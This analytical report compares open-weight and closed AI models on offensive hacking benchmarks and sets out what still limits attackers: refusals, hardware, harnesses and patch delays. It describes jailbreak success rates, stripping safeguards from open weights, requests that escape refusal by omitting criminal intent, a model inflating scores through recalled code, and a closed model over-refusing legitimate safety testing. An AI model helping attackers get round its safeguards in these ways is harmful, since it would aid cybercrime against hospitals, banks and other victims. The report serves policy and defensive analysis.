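On AISI's narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the most capable models of four months earlier. This held at all four difficulty levels, so success on easy tasks wasn't making up for failures on the expert ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI repeated the comparison with all 96 tasks and a budget of 50 million tokens per task, the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones.

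CAISI used different tests and also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. It rated GLM-5.2's overall ability as similar to GPT-5.2's, from December 2025. GLM-5.2 was therefore about four months behind closed models in hacking and six months behind overall.

By June, however, Opus 4.6 was no longer the best closed model. CAISI also compared GLM-5.2 with three stronger closed models on ExploitBench and on CTF-Archive, a collection of difficult "capture the flag" challenges, the puzzles used in hacking competitions.

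| Test (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

GLM-5.2 trailed all three on both tests, but the size of the gap varied by test and by model. It was 19 points behind GPT-5.5 at exploits and 31 at puzzles, and 36 points behind Mythos Preview at exploits and 26 at puzzles.

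On a narrow task, the gap can disappear. SecureWorld's *Alert* describes a test by the security company Semgrep on a single type of flaw, in which a web application lets one user open another user's records. GLM-5.2 got an F1 score of about 39%, compared with 32% to 37% for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. (F1 combines the share of reported flaws that are real with the share of real flaws that the model reports.) The headline was that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs, but Semgrep compared it with Claude Code, and only on one kind of bug.

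### Building a complete exploit

In July the best open-weight models could get part of the way to a browser exploit but couldn't finish one. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives Kimi K3 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models averaged 20. A criminal using K3 would have needed another model, or a skilled person, for the last and most damaging part.

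Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 ExploitBench attempts, about one in eight, and Mythos Preview did so in 56 of 410. Chance could easily produce a difference of six successes, so the two models are hard to tell apart on this test.

Anthropic also ran 100 randomly selected tasks from an internal benchmark in which the model has to take full control of a program's execution. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and, according to Ahmed, Mythos Preview succeeded on 6%. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 all scored zero. GLM-5.3's four successes would be weak evidence by themselves, because if two equally good models had four successes between them, one model would have all four about one time in eight. Luck is a less likely explanation given that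 four other models scored zero and there was a similar jump on ExploitBench.

The improvement in a few weeks was deliberate. Axios reported when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 that the company had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute later evaluated the model and, in results published on 30 October, found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits.

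CAISI published its own assessment, independent of Anthropic's, on 17 September. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model so far for cybersecurity tasks and estimated that it trailed leading American systems by about four months. That estimate fits with Anthropic's result, since four months before August is April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared.

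Benchmarks built on known software flaws can't show whether a model helps find new ones, so Anthropic also had researchers use GLM-5.3 to look for them. Kumari reports that they found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in the software of network devices, and that in one session the model combined several new flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into a working exploit. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from two flaws that were already public. This took the model eight hours, which cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, and required 20 minutes of a person's attention. Anthropic's people are specialists, though, and may achieve much more in 20 minutes than a novice would.

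### Attacking a whole network

Open-weight models fall further behind when they have to keep an attack going over many steps. On "The Last Ones", one of AISI's ranges, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, so it trailed by almost seven months instead of four. It matched Opus 4.6's progress up to step 11 and then stalled, though it reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. That put V4-Pro more than seven months behind on this range, compared with five months on short tasks. AISI's other ranges gave broadly similar results.

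AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has far fewer of them. It also can't tell from these results whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of its plan.

Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, six steps further than GLM-5.2, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which UK AISI and CAISI take as evidence that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it access and tells it to. With only one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Four closed models had already completed the range, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. An updated version of Mythos Preview had done it six times by May, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude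 Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It also became the first model to complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts.

The security company Irregular found much the same pattern in its own tests. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes three sets of tests: short technical tasks, multi-stage attacks (CyScenarioBench) and open-ended research on real software (FrontierCyber). K3 did well on the short tasks and became the first open-weight model to complete a CyScenarioBench attack. GLM-5.2 had often managed the early stages but never finished one. On FrontierCyber, K3 made progress but had no verified success. Irregular concludes that open-weight models have enough security knowledge but are not reliable enough to recover from setbacks and complete a long operation.

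At the end of 2025, every model publicly evaluated on CyScenarioBench scored zero. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular saw the first progress in GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. K3's weights came out in late July, so open-weight models took about seven months to reach the same threshold. AISI estimated a similar lag for GLM-5.2 on its ranges, even though the two organisations used different tests and models.

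GLM-5.3 went further than K3. It completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result the company has recorded for an open-weight model. In these scenarios it moved from one machine to others, recovered from failed approaches, and wrote and repaired its own tools. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment. The Straits Times cautions that the tests weren't identical, but modest differences in difficulty probably don't explain a gap this large.

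The newest comparison makes the gap look much smaller. The Geek, a Russian technology site, reports on two tests by the evaluation company Vals. In one, the model had to get into a mock corporate network through a public website. In the other, it had to break into one company's network to reach another's. A DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average, while OpenAI's most advanced cyber model, available only to trusted partners, completed 81%. The two models did equally well on some tasks.

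Vals' results may differ from Irregular's because Vals' testers did more of the work for the models. The Geek describes the models in the Vals tests as carrying out multi-stage instructions, whereas Irregular's scenarios required the model to choose its own route, coordinate interdependent steps and recover from mistakes. If Vals' instructions supplied part of the plan, the tests left out some of what open-weight models do worst. The averages also count individual tasks, so a model that completes 73% of them may still fail most attacks if every part of an attack has to work. It is also unclear which OpenAI model Vals tested, because The Geek calls it "Daybreak", the name of OpenAI's trusted-access programme.

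### The price of an attempt

Open-weight models are cheaper to run than the closed models they match, sometimes by a factor of about 70. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

That comparison ignores whether the runs succeed, so AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. The open-weight models were still cheaper. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These savings are estimates, because AISI ran the open-weight models through outside hosts and didn't pay the developers' own prices. Vals reports a similar difference, with an attack costing $2 to $3 in tokens with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol.

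If attempts are cheap, an attacker can partly make up for a model's unreliability by running it many times. A model with an independent 10% chance of completing an attack on each attempt has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. But more attempts don't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step. Tests on simulated ranges also overstate how well this works, because failed attempts there don't alert anyone. Rayan Krishnan, the head of Vals, thinks the low cost of open-weight models also gives security teams a strong incentive to use them instead of closed ones.

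### Do the open-weight models refuse?

Open-weight models' refusals depend more on how a request sounds than on what the model is asked to do. CAISI wrote 30 requests with an obviously malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when testers added publicly known jailbreaks. CAISI also gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building working exploits but don't mention a crime, and it never refused in up to 300 turns. A criminal who doesn't state a criminal purpose would probably get the same help.

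Later models were no stricter about this kind of work. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks for UK AISI and CAISI, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks. Fasano and colleagues report a 64% to 100% success rate for getting past GLM-5.3's safeguards, but that rate applies to requests the model would otherwise have refused, not to technical work it accepts without a workaround.

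CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse these models. It tested only what users could obtain by changing their requests, not by altering the models.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the spread in AISI's estimate of four to seven months comes from task length. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on narrow tasks and nearly seven on a 32-step attack. This is because two models that look almost equal on single tasks can differ greatly in an attack on a whole network. If a model completes each step of an attack with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes all n steps with probability pⁿ. A model that succeeds at 99% of steps would finish a 32-step attack about 72% of the time, and one that succeeds at 95% would finish about 19% of the time. These per-step success rates are hypothetical, and real steps vary in difficulty.

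Testers also differ in how much effort they put into elicitation, which means adjusting a model's instructions, settings and harness to get its best performance. AISI made no special effort at this for open-weight models and thinks its results probably slightly understate what those models can do. An attacker who spends weeks tuning one model might therefore get better results than the testers did.

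Even the same organisation can get different scores for the same model. CAISI's early July report gave GLM-5.2 21.4% on ExploitBench, while its joint report with AISI later that month gave 24%. That difference is about a third of Kimi K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 in the later report, so a gap of two or three points is weak evidence that one model is better. The testers had to limit which tests they ran on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted. Its overall hacking score comes from ExploitBench alone, so they gave it a wider margin of error.

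CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which could have performed worse than the original, but Z.ai appears to serve the same version to its own customers. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, on science questions and mathematics, to check that its set-up worked.

Another problem is that CAISI and AISI tested the closed models with system-level safeguards, such as classifiers, switched off so that refusals wouldn't lower the scores. This is the right way to measure a model's capability, and it suits a comparison with vetted defenders, who get versions with fewer restrictions. But it doesn't show what a criminal can get from the public version. Suppose a closed model could complete an attack 60% of the time, but its public version blocks nine out of ten attempts. The criminal then succeeds 6% of the time, so an open-weight model that succeeds 10% of the time and never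 refuses is the better tool, despite being far less capable. The published scores help estimate c in the earlier ledger, which is the substitute's effectiveness compared with the unrestricted closed model. How many criminals switch depends instead on how the substitute compares with the help they can still get from the closed model.

Some scores reflect memory as well as skill. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. According to Pogorelec, code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original can compare it with the altered version, which is much easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar code. In some runs the remembered code gave the model an early clue, and in others it only supported what the model had already found. Cutting off internet access doesn't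 prevent this kind of recall. Irregular has seen it in closed models too, so it inflates the scores of both open and closed models, and it isn't clear which benefit more.

These differences make it hard to combine results from different testers. AISI and CAISI report that the most capable models achieved code execution on about half of the ExploitBench tasks, but Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview produced complete exploits in only 14% of attempts. The joint report doesn't name the models behind its average, and the harnesses and definitions of success may differ too. The gap between K3's zero in one evaluation and GLM-5.3's 12% in the other is therefore not an exact measure of progress. Anthropic's internal benchmark is better evidence that GLM-5.3 moved ahead of K3, because the same tester ran both models.

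Estimates of GLM-5.3's lag also differ. The American government puts it at about four months, and Barry puts it at six to seven. Both are within AISI's range for the earlier models, so the lag didn't clearly shrink between June and August, even though the open-weight models improved a great deal.

### The lag behind one model and the distance to the best

A lag of four months can sound as if open-weight models are almost level with closed ones. It means only that they have matched a closed model that is four months old. How far they trail the best closed model of the day is a separate quantity, and it depends on how much closed models improved in those four months. If they improve at a steady rate, then

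**distance = lag × rate of improvement**

Open-weight models can fall further behind closed ones in capability even if their lag in months stays the same. If closed models improved by 50 points a month on CAISI's scale (an invented rate) and open-weight models trailed by five months, the gap would be 250 points. An open-weight model would then solve about 19% of the tasks that the best closed model solves half the time. If closed models began improving twice as fast and the lag stayed at five months, the gap would grow to 500 points and the share would fall to about 5%.

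The same arithmetic applies to AISI's estimate of the lag, whose midpoint fell from eight months to five and a half. If closed models had meanwhile begun to improve about 45% faster, the gap in ability would have stayed the same. AISI doesn't give a single rate of improvement, but it says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began in 2023. In July it warned that its estimate couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. According to Anthropic's evidence, GLM-5.3 did so within five months, at least for building exploits.

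However, Anthropic had released Mythos 5 by then. Baptista and Chen's report on the launch of GLM-5.3 gives Z.ai's own comparison of the two models. The comparison includes CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find security flaws in code and confirm that they are real, and a timed test of how many attack-development tasks a model can finish.

| Test, as reported by Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
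|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

Nobody had independently verified these figures when Baptista and Chen reported them. Z.ai had an obvious reason to choose flattering tests, which makes its admission that GLM-5.3 trailed on three of the four measures more credible. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. It also fell further behind as the test went on. It had completed 58% as many tasks as Mythos 5 after two hours and 53% as many after six. In the last four hours, GLM-5.3 completed 25 more tasks and Mythos 5 completed 66 more.

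Z.ai's figures don't contradict Anthropic's claim that GLM-5.3 is nearly as good as "Mythos", because Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview, from April, while Z.ai compared it with Mythos 5, from June. GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and its results on Irregular's scenarios suggest that open-weight models still trail closed ones by a wide margin in long attacks.

Which quantity matters depends on the target. Suppose a clinic runs software with a flaw that Mythos Preview could have exploited in April. The clinic's risk depends on how soon attackers can get a model with similar ability. One became available for download less than five months after Anthropic's announcement, although an attacker would still need the hardware and skill to use it. Astra's greater ability doesn't make the clinic any safer. The distance between models matters more for a bank that searches its own systems with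 Mythos 5, since the bank may find and fix flaws that an attacker with GLM-5.3 can't yet exploit. The bank can keep that advantage as long as closed models stay ahead and it still has access to them.

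## What still limits an attacker who turns to an open-weight model?

GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, but a criminal who downloads it still has to deal with its refusals, find computers that can run it, and supply whatever tools and knowledge it lacks before using it in an attack. In the ledger, these obstacles lower s, the share of refused attackers who switch, and c, the effectiveness of what they switch to. The smaller the obstacles, the more of the misuse that closed models block will reappear elsewhere.

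### Safeguards on a private copy

Someone with a private copy can leave out classifiers and monitoring. The effects of refusal training come with the download because they are in the weights, but the user can change the weights. CAISI notes in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist jailbreaks.

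Ahmed reports that the released version of GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models did. After Anthropic removed the safeguards from a copy, that copy refused only 6% of such requests, and a modified copy of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash refused 14%. These figures don't measure how well the modified copies could still hack. Removing safeguards can damage a model's other abilities, so an attacker may have to accept a less capable model to get one that refuses less.

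Many attackers won't need to remove a model's safeguards. The safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both legitimate and harmful uses. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of them, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark. SaferAI's tasks probably resembled CAISI's exploit-building tasks more than CAISI's openly malicious requests, most of which GLM-5.2 refused.

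SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Its unfinished benchmark is a poor basis for comparing the hacking skill of GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.7, but it is good evidence of who can get help from each model. On these tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 would help anyone who asked, while the closed Opus 4.7 would refuse almost everyone, including SaferAI, which was doing legitimate safety testing. Strictness that stops criminals can therefore also stop people from measuring the danger.

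Researchers have looked for safeguards that survive changes to the weights. In a November update to their *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) called the methods for reducing risk from open-weight models "immature". One method, unlearning, tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model and prevent it from being relearned, but later studies reversed the effect with little effort. Keeping harmful material out of the training data seems to last longer, though interest in it has mostly been for biology. It suits hacking less well, because attackers need much of the same knowledge as good programmers, and developers don't want to sell a model that is bad at programming. The update is about a year old, but Anthropic's results with GLM-5.3 give no sign that Z.ai has solved the problem.

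### Why removable safeguards still deter some people

An ordinary user whose request is refused has to learn that modified versions exist, find one, trust a file from a stranger and get it running. Some people will give up, like the offenders in the crime-prevention studies who didn't think another target was worth the trouble.

In Commey's model, deterring these people can justify default safeguards even though sophisticated attackers remove them. To illustrate the possible effect with the ledger's invented figures, suppose that 30% of the opportunists who can't use a closed model switch to a substitute, as before, but that 60% would switch if open-weight models came without safeguards. Removing the defaults would then raise the total remaining harm from 60.6 units to 63.4. If opportunists caused 60 of the 100 units instead of 20, it would raise the total from about 39 to about 47.

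This deterrence is fragile because only one person has to remove a model's safeguards before others can use the altered version. Ahmed notes that such versions of open-weight models are common on Hugging Face, and that people make them mainly to simulate attacks in security testing. A novice then needs to know where to find one and how to run it, but not how to alter a model.

Many image models run on an ordinary home computer, and Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight ones have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The largest language models need more powerful hardware, and that requirement may protect the public from novices more than the models' refusals do.

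### Hardware and hosting

A model normally runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the chips running it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators. Ahmed likewise thinks running a modified GLM-5.3 at a workable level would take an enormous amount of computing power. This rules out a teenager with a gaming computer, but an organised gang can rent the hardware. At an assumed price of $2 per accelerator per hour, 64 accelerators would cost about $3,000 a day, which a gang could recover from one modest ransom.

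The easiest way to rent is to pay a hosting company that already runs the model. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out that any company with servers can offer this service because the weights are public. Its examples include Amazon, Microsoft, and specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks. But the attacker normally gets the standard version with its refusals intact, and every request goes through the host's computers.

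An attacker can avoid both problems by renting computers and installing a modified copy of the model himself. The company that owns the computers can see the customer and the bill, but not necessarily what he asks the model. But he has to pay for whole machines and know how to run a very large model on them.

Hosts that run open-weight models for customers could restore some of the restraint lost when a developer publishes the weights, but there is little public evidence on how often they refuse requests or close accounts. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro through outside hosts, and safeguards largely didn't impede its work, so those hosts apparently allowed simulated attacks on company networks. However, a government tester may have had permission that an ordinary customer wouldn't get, and a host might notice a criminal only after several sessions.

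Competition gives hosts a reason not to monitor customers closely. According to the Manhattan Institute, it pushes their prices towards the cost of computing, which probably leaves little money for reviewing suspicious sessions. If one host turns a customer away, the customer can also buy access to the same model from another. A strict host therefore faces the same problem as a restrained developer, except that the substitute is identical to the model it refused to provide.

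Smaller models such as GLM-5.3-Flash further reduce the hardware an attacker needs. In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from two public flaws for $20.40, which Ahmed estimates would buy 100 million to 300 million tokens. It didn't find those flaws itself, but a gang may not need a model that can if its victims are slow to install fixes.

### Skill and the harness

An attacker whose model runs and complies with requests still needs a good harness. In the experiment by Riegler and colleagues, a 1.2-billion-parameter model found all nine planted weaknesses with hand-built components around it, but could trigger none without them. These components included rules for spotting suspicious patterns in code and a collection of test inputs chosen to trigger crashes. The program the model searched had only about 550 lines and included safe code that looked dangerous.

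The full pipeline took about four minutes on a laptop. When the model had to write its own test inputs, some contained placeholder text instead of real data. It found the line of code for two weaknesses without help, but correctly named the type of only one.

The model contributed almost nothing even to the successful run. The hand-written rules and inputs account for seven of the nine finds, and another component had already made the only find credited to the model. The team had also revised the pipeline through five versions while testing it on the same nine weaknesses, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform on other software. Riegler and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument on the difference between the two runs.

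AgentFlow, a system by Liu and colleagues that Riegler and colleagues describe, provides a much harder test. It uses software, rather than people, to design the harness by repeatedly proposing changes to it. AgentFlow used an open-weight model to find ten previously unknown flaws in a production web browser, all confirmed by the browser's maker. Two were critical because they allowed an escape from the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer. The search used 192 graphics processors for seven days, or about 32,000 processor-hours, which would cost roughly $65,000 at the same assumed price of $2 an hour. A state or a rich gang could afford that, but it would still have to turn the flaws into exploits.

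Harnesses make a large difference to stronger models too. Riegler and colleagues cite a comparison on 89 computer tasks in which one model succeeded about 20% of the time with the worst publicly ranked harness and about 80% with the best. In the Semgrep test where GLM-5.2 scored 39%, Semgrep's purpose-built pipeline scored between 53% and 61%, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*.

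A good harness can also make up for an older model. Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) reports that the Chinese technology company's system of cooperating agents completed 84.8% of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks with GLM-5.2. Mythos 5 scored 83.8% in Z.ai's published comparison. Tencent's system had reached 84.0% with GLM-5.1, so the newer model added less than one point. However, Tencent was testing its own product, and scores this close may mean that the best systems have already solved most of the CyberGym tasks they can. The scores don't show that GLM-5.2 in a good harness equals Mythos 5 at building exploits.

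In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini ran eight models in the same harness, which their company, Hacktron, uses for its security tests. Each model searched a small web application for 15 flaws that the maintainers had since fixed. The fixes came out after the models' stated training cutoffs, and the agents had no internet access, so the models are unlikely to have known the answers. The best closed models only narrowly outperformed the open-weight ones. If this holds for larger targets, a gang that already has a good harness could switch to an open-weight model without losing much performance.

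### Is the model or the harness the real barrier?

AgentFlow supports Riegler and colleagues' doubts about restricting individual models better than their own experiment does, because that experiment relied almost entirely on conventional software analysis. People could already find simple flaws that way before language models existed, so showing that they still can is of little help to a developer deciding whether to withhold a model like Mythos Preview.

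They also point out that AISI reported on a second developer's model on 30 April 2026, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That model solved 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and completed the same 32-step network attack in two of ten attempts. They take this as evidence that the capability had already spread, but the second model was also closed. An attacker couldn't download it, and its developer could still block requests and ban users.

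The planted-flaw experiment can also support the case for restraint, since an ordinary criminal has no expert to build a harness. Riegler and colleagues accept much of this, saying that their pipeline took months of work and specialist knowledge, and that the typical attacker would have nothing without the frontier model. But they reply that policy is aimed at states, organised criminals and other persistent attackers, who can build harnesses, and that anyone can use a harness once somebody publishes it.

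That reply is convincing about states but less so about gangs, whose skills vary widely. Publishing a harness also helps attackers less when it only works on the software it was built for. The pipeline that found all nine planted weaknesses might find very few in a hospital's records system. General-purpose harnesses like AgentFlow are a bigger concern because they can adapt to a new target, although AgentFlow needed a large cluster to do it.

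This experiment is a poor defence of restraint, mainly because an attacker refused by a closed model wouldn't switch to one with 1.2 billion parameters. They would choose something like GLM-5.3, which needs much less help. It wrote and repaired its own tools in Irregular's attack scenarios, and its smaller version needed only 20 minutes of a person's attention in Anthropic's test. Riegler and colleagues didn't vary the size of the model, so their results can't show how much of the harness a stronger model could replace. The other tests suggest that it could replace a good deal, and that attackers will need less and less skill as open-weight models improve.

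For now, the need for a harness probably limits opportunists a lot, gangs somewhat and capable states very little. Opportunists could quickly overcome that limit if criminals start selling access to a complete system, as the NCSC expected them to.

### How the delays combine

An attacker can have the weights for weeks before he can use them. In Commey's model, effective access begins only when he also has everything else he needs, such as computers and a working harness. The delay is as long as the slowest of these takes if he can arrange them at the same time, or the sum of all the delays if he has to arrange them one after another.

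Suppose a gang needs one week to rent computers and eight weeks to build a harness. If it does both at once, it is ready after eight weeks. Renting computers faster wouldn't bring the attack forward, but a ready-made harness would bring it forward by seven weeks. Controls on hosting would do little to slow this gang unless they made renting take more than eight weeks or stopped the gang from running the model at all.

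The wait for open weights adds to this. However, a gang can prepare much of its harness with an older model and swap in a better one when it comes out. Hacktron's test suggests this can work, at least for finding flaws in small web applications. After the first switch, experienced attackers could start using each new open-weight model with very little extra delay.

### Closed models leak too

Some attackers who are refused by one closed model can switch to another, because safeguards vary greatly between developers. The research nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks on each of four closed models and counted universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as hacking. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports 448 for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding a universal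 jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

A successful jailbreak doesn't always produce useful help. In a separate experiment, Riegler and colleagues made 225 attacks on each of two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. An automated grader rated 40% of the attacks on Claude as successful, but one of the researchers read the responses and found that none gave usable instructions for causing harm. For GPT-4o, the grader rated 61% of attacks as successful, and the researcher found that 46% produced usable instructions. Only one person assessed whether the instructions were usable, but three automated graders using a stricter standard also rated GPT-4o as much more harmful than Claude.

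A poorly guarded closed model may be the easiest substitute, since it runs on its developer's hardware and often comes with a capable harness. But the developer can repair its safeguards for every user at once, as The Next Web notes.

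## Do defenders gain from the delay?

Delaying attackers prevents harm only on systems that someone repairs before the delay ends. Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners on 7 April 2026 and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, so the first partners had 143 days to find and fix flaws. They found thousands of serious ones, and a few partners, such as Mozilla, shipped fixes within weeks. But in the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself, fewer than 2% of the suspected flaws had a fix by about the end of that period. Anthropic's figures don't show how many users had installed those fixes.

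### Where the time goes

A model that reviews code produces reports of suspected flaws. Someone has to validate each report by reproducing the problem and judging how serious it is. The finder then discloses the flaw privately to the software's maintainers, who write, test and release a fix. Users remain open to attack until they install the new version, however early someone found the flaw.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that security researchers normally wait 90 days after finding a flaw before publishing it, or about 45 days after a fix if one is released sooner. A flaw found after 30 May could therefore still have been unfixed on 28 August without anyone missing a deadline.

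Installing fixes adds more time. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The flaw would let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed the library, but a device remains vulnerable until it gets the new version.

AI has mainly made the first step cheaper. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* splits the cost of a fix into generating candidates (G), validating them (V), preparing tests and patches (R), and the maintainers' own review and release work (T). If a model produces N candidates and a share π of them are real flaws, then

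**cost per accepted fix = (G + V + R + T) / (N × π)**

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 candidate flaws cost $200 each to generate and $400 each to validate, that 90 are real, and that each real flaw needs another $1,400 of work. Each accepted fix then costs about $2,070. If generation were free, that would fall only to about $1,840. If generation still cost $200 but only 20 of the 100 candidates were real, each fix would cost $4,400, because people would spend most of their validation time on false alarms.

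### What Project Glasswing found

Anthropic began with about 50 partners that build or maintain widely used software. By 22 May, most had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic put the total at more than 10,000. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. These partners are a sensible choice because a fix in widely used software also protects people without access to the model. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but it had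 admitted only about 200 organisations.

The newcomers had less time than Anthropic expected. In June it predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 came from only one company, but anyone could download it 87 days after the announcement.

Outsiders can't check the figure of 10,000. Anthropic withholds the details until users have installed the fixes, since publishing them earlier would help attackers. Schneier on Security's blog post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* objects that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking readers to take its data on trust. Both positions are reasonable, since the secrecy protects users but also means that the partners' results rest on Anthropic's claims about its own product.

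### How many flaws had a fix?

Anthropic gives much more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows the status of the high- and critical-severity flaws as of 22 May.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
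| Fixed | 75 |

The 530 include 175 that Anthropic passed on without assessing them, because some maintainers preferred to get reports directly.

There were too few people to check the reports and act on them, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. False alarms were a smaller problem, because about nine in ten of the assessed flaws were real. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, but that average presumably covers only flaws already fixed, so the typical wait is probably longer.

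Late May was also early to judge, because most reports were still within the 90 days. Anthropic says it may have missed fixes that maintainers released without announcing them.

Garrity (2026) counted again in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, when the project was almost five months old, around the time GLM-5.3's weights appeared. By then Anthropic listed 26,153 findings of all severities and had reported about 2,500 of them to maintainers. Its public ledger showed 202 as fixed and 2,096 as reported but not confirmed as fixed, while Anthropic claimed 421 fixes on its dashboard. Even the higher figure is 1.6% of the findings and about 17% of those reported.

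If the count of 421 fixed flaws is right, maintainers had fixed about 20 a week since April. At that pace, they would need nearly two more years to fix the rest of the flaws already reported. The pace may well improve, since many of the reports were probably recent, but most of these flaws were clearly still unfixed when attackers could first download a comparable model.

Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, doubts Anthropic's claim that about 91% of its findings are real. He points out that the ledger contains more withdrawn and duplicate reports than fixed flaws. That comparison is weak evidence against the claim, because withdrawn and duplicate reports make up only 9% of the ledger, and a maintainer can dismiss a false alarm much faster than fix a real flaw.

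His evidence on severity is stronger. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude had called 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers agreed on only 51.3%. If the partners' count of 10,000 relied on similar ratings, the number of serious flaws might be nearer 6,000. Results also vary by project. Mythos Preview reported five findings in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and the maintainer confirmed one as a vulnerability.

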